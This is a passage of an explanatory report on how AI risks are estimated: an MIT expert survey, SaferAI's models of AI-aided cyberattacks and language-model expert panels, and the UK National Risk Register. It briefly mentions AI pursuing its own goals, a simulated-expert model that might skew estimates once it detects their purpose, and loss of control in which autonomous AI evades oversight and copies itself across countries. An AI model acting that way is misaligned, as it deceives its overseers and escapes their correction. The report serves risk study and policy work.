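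Participants rated severity only for risks in which they said they had expertise. On average, each claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings nobody can explain, so no severity figure represents the views of all 272 experts.

All 272 experts answered one question, which asked them to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field because they had heard a lot about them, or that the severity scale misses something people care about.

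### The severity scale

According to MIT FutureTech, participants answered the severity question by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm, based on how likely each was to result from a given risk over the next five years. Giving "catastrophic" 20 points meant assigning it a 20% probability. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
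|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

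The money column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the draft scale, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, but a pilot with six testers showed that this was too low, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the minimum for the top level to $100 billion but did not change the maximum for the level below. They acknowledge that a $50 billion loss now fits into neither level. The property damage column has the same gap, and the civil rights column goes from "thousands" of people to "hundreds of thousands".

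Plausible losses fall in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", including the yearly cybercrime losses that LEAP's median expert forecast for 2031. A fraud specialist thinking of losses this size had to round down or up. The question is also unclear about whether to add up losses over the five years. At the 2025 rate of nearly $21 billion a year, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would total about $105 billion over five years, which is above the catastrophic threshold, although AI causes only part of them.

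The levels are also hard to compare across kinds of harm. The researchers wonder whether authoritarian lock-in should be ranked with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Their example of a catastrophic infrastructure collapse is "multiple countries without power", which would fit the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, even though it was mostly over within a day.

### What the panel estimated

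Participants filled in the scale twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the largest reported figures.

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
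|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | about 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, including the welfare of AI systems, which the researchers left out of their charts because participants interpreted the question differently.

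Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half, while power centralisation fell by about two-fifths. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, and they described mitigations in only one sentence, so each participant imagined a different set of policies. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that competitive dynamics are easier to fix than power centralisation.

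The official list of the five most severe risks uses another measure, the average level of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. A risk can rank high on it because experts are confident that it will do substantial damage, even if they consider a catastrophe less likely. False information made the list with a score of 3.44 and a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, while AI pursuing its own goals did not, although its probability of catastrophe was 17%.

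### Eighteen risks at 10%

The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, into one overall probability. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

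The risks are far from independent because their definitions overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do so. A single AI-designed pathogen could count under both, and also under competitive dynamics if a rushed release had made it possible. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published averages are compatible with any chance from about 21.5% to near certainty.

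The word "catastrophic" can also make people picture a sudden disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the study's catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the question was about levels of harm over five years, and that harm could build up gradually through lost jobs or eroded privacy.

The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The guidelines they cite come from dam safety, where the main concern is people drowning. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by that standard, but it's less clear how the standard applies when the 10% also covers financial losses and total surveillance.

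### Why the figures exceed LEAP's

The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%. LEAP's median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, so the MIT figure is about 270 times the first and more than 20 times the second.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the harm. LEAP defines a catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, while the MIT threshold is one million deaths. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about a much smaller disaster in the same survey, the answers implied a chance of about 16% by 2031, at least 16 times higher than the panel's figure for the larger catastrophe.

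But that doesn't close the gap. LEAP's smaller disaster requires only 50 deaths and can come from any use of AI, whereas the MIT figure requires a million deaths, or something the researchers treat as equivalent, from one of 24 risks. All else equal, the MIT figure should be well below 16%.

The choice of average explains some of the remaining difference. MIT reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The MIT answers were probably skewed by such high answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the researchers give a mean of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. With 84 raters, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority must have given very high figures while most gave low ones. If the answers followed a beta distribution, a standard curve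 for quantities between 0 and 100%, the median would be around 5%. This is a rough reconstruction, but it suggests that using medians could cut the MIT figure to about a quarter of its current value.

The MIT scale also counts many more kinds of harm than LEAP's main catastrophe question, which counts only deaths. MIT FutureTech told participants to use the highest severity level if several kinds of harm were possible. Someone who expected AI to help create a total surveillance state could therefore put points on "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths. This probably matters most for power centralisation, but the size of the effect can't be measured because each participant gave one set of points per risk and did not divide it by kind of harm.

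The question's format may also have raised the answers. People who divide probability among listed options tend towards equal shares, which would be 20 points each for five levels. When dividing 100 points, they are also unlikely to give any level as little as a tenth of a point, yet LEAP's figure for slow progress is smaller than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with examples of rare events showed how much the format can change estimates of tiny probabilities.

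It is also unclear which harms the question counts as coming "from" AI. A reader, Vasco Grilo, commented on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the study's leaders. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, and suggested that if they barely changed, AI might have become associated with dangers that already existed. Inequality and cyberattacks would exist without AI, and the study has no estimate for a world without it. LEAP's question about catastrophes from any cause at least allows a comparison.

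The panels also contained different people, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The MIT participants were AI risk specialists who rated the risks closest to their own work, and the researchers accept that superforecasters would probably have given lower figures. LEAP recruited more widely. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were also fairly worried, and their median probability for a catastrophe on LEAP's scale by 2030 was only 0.35%.

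| Source of the difference | MIT study | LEAP Wave 9 | Can the published data isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Over 10% of humanity dead | Largely, from LEAP's question on smaller disasters |
| Average | Mean | Median | Roughly, from the confidence intervals |
| Kinds of harm | Ten | Deaths | No |
| Form of question | 100 points over five levels, for each risk | One probability for all AI causes | No |
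| People | AI risk specialists | Broader group of experts | No |

Separating the last three would require putting the same question to both panels, or splitting one panel at random between the two formats. The MIT researchers instead compare their figures with those on forecasting platforms and find that they agree to within a factor of ten. That is a loose fit, since a factor of ten either side of 21.5% covers everything from about 2% to 100%.

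### Who is exposed and who should act

Participants also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did other affected people, such as consumers or employees subject to an AI system's decisions. This second group scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Participants considered governments, regulators and standards bodies about as responsible as the developers. Companies that supply computing power and data scored about 2 for vulnerability.

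One participant disagreed, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that if society blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make blunt knives. Others replied that developers choose the design and the training data, and that fixing a problem at that stage protects everyone downstream.

The researchers found the strongest consensus at the extremes. Participants reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule partly explains this pattern, because it requires at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) to match it exactly. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur even when far fewer than half the answers are 3.

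The people who bear a risk are normally not the ones who manage it. Airline passengers, for example, rely on engineers and regulators to prevent crashes. The researchers object that aviation has binding standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible people act, while AI has few equivalents. They add that a developer that slows down to be careful bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it comes from economics rather than from the survey.

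Slattery told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that a key aim was to find out "who needs to do what differently". The survey shows more clearly who is responsible than what they should do differently. It combined duty, ability and causal influence into one responsibility score, so a high score for governments could mean that they have the power to act or only that they ought to. Frontier AI companies and governments, the two groups that participants held most responsible, also had little say in the result, since they employed 21 of the 227 participants whose employer is known.

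## Expert estimates inside a model of AI-aided cyberattacks

LEAP and the MIT study asked experts to judge whole catastrophes. SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, breaks a risk into parts that a specialist can estimate one at a time, then calculates the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

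The researchers want to be able to say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level on a test, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Developers' capability thresholds cannot support such a statement because they don't measure harm.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

The researchers first chose attack scenarios, each defined by its attacker, victim and type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power plants, and left out cases where they expected AI to make little difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list. Because the scenarios were selected this way, they can't be used to estimate how much AI increases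 cybercrime as a whole, and they exclude any attack that AI makes possible for the first time.

In the second step, the researchers split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. An attacker must get through several stages to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. Experts estimate the probability of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage succeeded.

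The third step is to set a baseline for attackers who get no useful help from AI. It draws on official statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. Attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet, so sources can differ widely on the same figure. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To check whether such reviews work, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending a model to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the researchers accept that people who are given a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its numbers.

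The fourth step is to choose indicators of AI capability that anyone can measure. The researchers used benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks, because trials with human participants are expensive and soon go out of date. From about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, they picked Cybench, which has 40 contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 flaws from real software. They ranked the tasks by difficulty so they could describe an AI system by the hardest task it can reliably solve. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

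Fifth, experts estimate the uplift. They estimate what value a factor would have if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve and the attacker had full access to the AI. They do this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve from test score to risk. Finally, a computer combines the estimates.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. SaferAI's experts held their discussion in an online workshop, where superforecasters questioned them about their reasons.

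Each estimate has four parts:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. the expert's confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Under IDEA, they choose a range first and then state how confident they are in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The organisers then fit a probability curve to the answers. A range of 4% to 16% given with 60% confidence produces a wider curve than the same range given with 90% confidence, because more of the probability must lie outside it.

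SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or experience of similar studies, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a mid-level criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Each expert was asked for 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five capability levels. The researchers had already left out any stage with a baseline probability of at least 85%, since AI could hardly raise it.

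Some answers suggest that this was too much. One expert's value for AI-aided attackers was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at all five levels. The researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if their colleagues are equally well informed. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence.

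### An invented example

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year. The attack has five stages, each with a 55% chance of success, so about 5% of attempts succeed (0.55⁵). Each successful attack does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is 1,000 × 5% × $200,000, or $10 million a year.

Now suppose that AI raises the number of attempts by half, the chance of success at each stage from 55% to 60%, and the damage per successful attack by a quarter. The gains across stages compound, so the overall chance of success rises to about 8%. The expected damage becomes 1,500 × 8% × $250,000, or $30 million. The total triples even though no single factor doubles, because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3).

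| | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 to 2,250 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million to $87 million |

To get the range for the total, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each factor from its curve, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. The top of the range is four times the bottom for each of the two least certain factors, but more than eight times the bottom for the total. The simulated totals average about $37 million, above the $30 million that the best guesses give, because the high totals lie much further from the middle than the low ones.

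The figures in the last column assume lognormal curves, on which half and double are equally likely errors. They also assume that errors in the factors are independent, so a low draw for one often offsets a high draw for another. If the errors all went the same way, the range would be $5 million to $180 million. Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by taking all the values in a draw from one randomly chosen expert. Mixing values from different experts would hide the consistently high totals produced by an expert who expects the worst on every factor.

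### Language models in place of experts

Estimating the ransomware scenario took eight weeks and about $10,000, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to help. The nine models together needed thousands of estimates. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds for the other eight models. Each simulated expert analysed the benchmark task, gave an estimate, and checked it for overconfidence. A human specialist then reviewed the results for implausible values.

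The simulated panels answered only once. In early trials, combining the answers and running another round did not noticeably improve them, although human panels usually improve somewhat in a second round. A likely reason is that five personas running on one language model share the same knowledge, whereas human experts know different things.

The researchers also ran a simulated panel on the ransomware scenario and compared it with the human panel. The simulated panel's probabilities differed from the human estimates by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated panel's. With only nine human experts and no record of outcomes, nobody can tell which panel was more accurate.

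The simulated experts also sometimes contradicted themselves by predicting less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions stated that it could solve all the easier ones too.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, most of all in amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. A long upper tail raises the average, so cutting it off lowers the expected damage even if nobody's best guess changes, and part of the fall was therefore an artefact of these ranges. The researchers advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

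### Testing the simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026, later revised). Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models. In their version of the Delphi method, language models play both the five experts and the mediator who runs the rounds.

The true probability that an attack succeeds is unknown, so the researchers began with a related task whose answers could be checked. They took the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest in a single round. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels' advantage largely disappeared,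 which suggests that they had been using what they knew about the systems. They had probably not just memorised the scores, since asking for Cybench scores from memory gave errors about three to four times as large.

This is good evidence that the panels can interpolate. On one benchmark, however, their largest miss came when the hidden system was better than every system they had been shown, and people assessing a new frontier model are in the same position. The panels' stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

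Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study of malware development, two human panels had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The simulated GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one of them, and the simulated Claude panel was 12.8 points from the same one. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both simulated panels gave estimates of about half the human median for 2050 under strong warming.

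The third was SaferAI's ransomware study. The simulated panels' estimates were again close to the human medians on probabilities but diverged from them on counts. The table gives the second-round medians for the most capable AI.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

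Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and about 158,000 for Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's own simulated panel, which ran on a different Claude model, had given lower counts than the humans. Whether simulated estimates are higher or lower than the humans' therefore depends on the language model, so no standard correction would fix the gap.

Using more personas on the same language model adds little variety to the estimates. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the language models still differed by 4.4. Agreement among five personas can therefore be closer to one repeated opinion than to five independent ones.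 Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between language models.

A second round can make an answer worse, as it did for one question about ransom payments. The briefing listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid, and a payment rate of 30%. The panels were supposed to start from $550,000, but in each panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth Claude persona interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000 at the lowest capability level. After receiving the others' answers, it classed its own as an outlier and cut it to $275,000. Human Delphi panels can fail in the same way, but here the researchers could read the reasoning, find the ambiguity and run the question again with clearer wording. Every persona then started within 6% of $550,000.

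The strongest argument for simulated panels is that they are quick and cheap to rerun. The GPT-5.1 version of the ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer ice-sheet measurements to the sea-level briefing, the GPT-5.1 medians fell by 11% to 28%. Few organisers could afford to reconvene human experts for each new piece of evidence, although a fast update may still be too large or too small.

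### Should experts estimate the parts or the whole?

A critic of SaferAI's approach has argued that the researchers should simply ask cybersecurity experts how much damage a given AI model will do in a year. They could then account for anything they consider important, including factors that SaferAI's risk model leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence or governments will step in. AI may also help defenders find flaws in their own software. An expert with a full description of a new AI model would know much more about it than two benchmark scores convey.

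In the invented example, if higher profits doubled the number of AI-aided attempts to 3,000, the expected damage would rise from $30 million to $60 million. It would be $15 million if the number of attempts stayed the same but better defences halved the chance of success to 4%. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success.

SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, as their experts told them, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question improved the estimates, but acknowledge that these may not apply to AI. They also want to know where the risk comes from. A defender could not tell from a single figure for annual damage which stage of an attack to concentrate on, and two experts could not tell which assumption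 they disagreed about.

The critic was not persuaded by the point that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part and still disagree on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have decided that for them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their account of the method. Experts who estimate separate stages may each picture a different way of carrying out the attack, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could really happen.

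SaferAI's researchers accept that they may lose the benefit of narrow questions when they combine the answers. They would like to ask broad questions too and use the answers to check the detailed model, but have lacked the time and money. Until someone does this, the case for decomposition is much stronger for finding out what drives a risk than for estimating its size. Adding a broad question would take little extra work, and a large gap between the experts' direct estimate and the model's total would show that the model had left out something they thought important.

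### What the 2026 workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI. The participants did not settle how detailed a model should be, and some doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little data, because it can make a guess look precise.

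A more detailed model also has more pairs of factors that may be correlated. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others, but most current risk models treat the factors as independent. Estimating all the correlations would add so many uncertain numbers that it might not improve the model.

Participants also had no test for whether a set of scenarios covers enough of the risk. They suggested that many current models in effect give a lower bound, because they add up only the attacks that someone thought to include. A lower bound can help a defender compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe, because that requires a figure that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.

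Participants preferred estimators who specialise in both AI and the threatened field, and found them the scarcest. They did not settle whether superforecasters could replace these specialists on narrow technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one stage of an attack. Simulated experts raised a concern about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A more capable language model might forecast better, but it might also detect what the estimate was for and skew its answer. Officials may distrust such estimates even when they are accurate.

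Validation is the hardest of these problems because there is no record of catastrophes to test a model against. Participants proposed checking parts of a model against controlled trials, such as measuring how much better novice hackers do on a set challenge with AI help. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before such trials. One of their models also implies that the number of ransomware attacks per group would rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a prediction that security companies could check against their own data.

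Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally preferred to do so when the evidence changes. Waiting makes uplift harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers build it into their routine work, and researchers may then have to recruit volunteers to work without AI to measure the baseline.

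## The UK National Risk Register and Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, runs the UK government's risk assessment. The assessment has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the National Risk Register. The department that would handle an emergency also estimates how likely and how severe it would be, whereas SaferAI's experts estimated the risk of cyberattacks that other people would have to deal with.

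The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It is meant mainly for emergency planners, businesses and charities. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from heavy snow to an attack on a NATO ally.

### A pandemic, from owner to matrix

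Every risk has an owner, the department responsible for its subject day to day. For a pandemic, this is the Department of Health and Social Care. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) justifies this arrangement by saying that the owner has the most relevant expertise, contacts and powers. The owner also has an interest in the score, since a high one can support a request for money or expose a lack of preparation.

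Officials consult experts inside and outside government to agree which risks to include. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists a lack of evidence among the problems that can arise at this stage. Requiring evidence keeps guesswork out of the register, but it favours risks that have happened before.

The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the guidance describes as a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". In the pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill, and health and care services are under extra pressure for several years. The government uses the scenario for planning and accepts that the actual share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower.

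The owner scores this scenario, not pandemics in general. If the department wrote a milder scenario in which a quarter of the population fell ill, the likelihood would rise and the impact might fall. Departments can include several versions of a risk when the impacts or plans would differ a lot. Flooding, for example, has separate versions for tides, rivers and surface water.

To score likelihood, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, which owners assess using data, models and expert analysis. It is two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because these threats change faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, assessors weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability,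 and combine the three into one percentage.

The table gives the five likelihood bands, along with the yearly chance that each implies if the risk stays constant.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious risk | Yearly chance, malicious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
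| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5.6% | 2.5% to 13% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |

The pandemic scenario scores 4, so the government's estimate could be anything from about one such pandemic a century to one every 18 years. Bands this wide suit planners who need to rank very different risks, but a risk's likelihood can change a lot without changing its score. The use of two assessment periods also makes malicious risks look less likely than they would on a common scale. A flood with a 10% likelihood over five years and a cyberattack with a 10% likelihood over two years both score 4, but the cyberattack's likelihood over five years would be about 23%.

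Impact also has five levels: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Owners assess seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour (including public outrage), security, international order and the environment. The 2023 method scored each kind from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combined the scores. In 2026, the overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so mild effects in some areas need not offset a disaster in another. The pandemic and a failure of the water supply both score 5. The government raised the water supply failure to 5 in this edition after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services.

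Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government then review the owner's work, each under an independent chair. In the 2023 process, reviewers added to or corrected the owner's information, pointed out uncertainties, helped resolve inconsistent impact scores and identified long-term trends. They started from the department's existing assessment, whereas participants in a Delphi study give their own estimates first. Reviewing a draft takes less time, but it may bias the experts towards the owner's figures, a concern SaferAI's researchers had about their own reviewers.

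Finally, the Cabinet Office places the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. For the 2023 edition, it also rated its confidence in each score and drew lines from the plotted point to show the uncertainty. For the most sensitive risks, it published only the average position of a group of related risks. Local planners then adapt the national assessment to their own areas. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), for example, uses the same five likelihood bands for the county's risks.

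### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Chronic risks appeared in the 2020 register, but the government left them out of the 2022 assessment and so out of the 2023 register. In July 2025 it published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

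The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced the Chronic Risks Analysis. They consulted departments, the devolved governments and outside experts, and chose 26 risks. They published assessments of 25 of them and held back the one on end-to-end encryption for further review.

The two offices considered probabilities less useful for risks that are continuous and affect many systems at once, so they used foresight methods instead. For each risk, they reviewed the literature and had officials and academics challenge the review. They then took possible futures from existing government scenarios, or from workshops where no scenarios existed, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The analysis has no likelihood bands or impact scores, so readers cannot use it to rank AI against climate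 change or a pandemic.

The four-page AI entry focuses on frontier AI. It covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, privacy, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs and tax revenue, inequality and energy use. The entry says that in the short term, easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. Over the longer term, it says the number of jobs AI will displace is uncertain, and it warns that an arms race between countries could make agreement on misuse harder.

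A diagram links AI to five other chronic risks, including organised crime and misinformation, and to two acute risks (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks). The entry also lists ways to reduce the risk, such as the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

The entry's evidence was old for such a fast-moving subject. Eight of its 14 footnotes cite material from 2023 or earlier, and the other six all cite government publications. According to the ministerial foreword, the whole analysis is a snapshot, and a new one will follow before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

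AI can also affect the register's assessments of acute risks. At every update, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the emergencies they assess. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make easier for less skilled attackers to carry out.

Whether this changes a score depends on which entry the owner counts it in. In the epidemic study, the median forecast for a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if AI could match top virologists. Suppose the health department included such epidemics in its pandemic entry and put the five-year chance of a natural pandemic at 10%. The total five-year chance would rise from about 11% to 17%, and the score would stay at 4. If a separate entry for biological attacks used the same forecasts, its two-year likelihood would rise from 0.6% to 3%, and its score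 from 2 to 3. These are not estimates for the UK, because the forecasts were for the whole world, but they show that a broad entry's score can stay the same even when one of the risks it covers becomes five times as likely.

### Loss of control

The House of Lords Library describes loss of control as the possibility that future autonomous AI systems could evade human oversight, and considers its likelihood and impact uncertain. MI5, the domestic security service, included it as a potential future threat in its October 2025 update. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not mention loss of control.

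The 2026 register does not appear to have an entry for an AI system escaping human control either. The new technology risks in the government's guide and the Cabinet Office's list of additions are failures of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also mentions a cyberattack on police systems. Such an AI system might cause some of these emergencies, but none of them is specifically about loss of control.

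In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February but did not commit to including them. He said that the government kept all the register's risks under review, that it treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

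An MP also asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control. In his answer of 5 March, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, cited the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He did not name any mechanism for coordinating departments.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has criticised the government for leaving acute AI risks out of the register. One defence is that the register is meant to contain only a representative set of risks. The government plans for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system caused the outage. Adding AI entries could also mean counting the same cyberattack twice.

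This defence works less well for emergencies that need an unusual response. Officials might have to find copies of an AI agent running on computers in several countries, shut them down and obtain information from the developer. The register also determines what the government prepares for. The government's internal review of readiness tests 23 response capabilities, such as evacuation, against planning assumptions drawn from the reasonable worst-case scenarios. If there is no scenario for loss of control, the review is unlikely to show whether anyone could deal with one. A scenario in the science department's own register may help that department, but it does not commit other departments to a shared plan.

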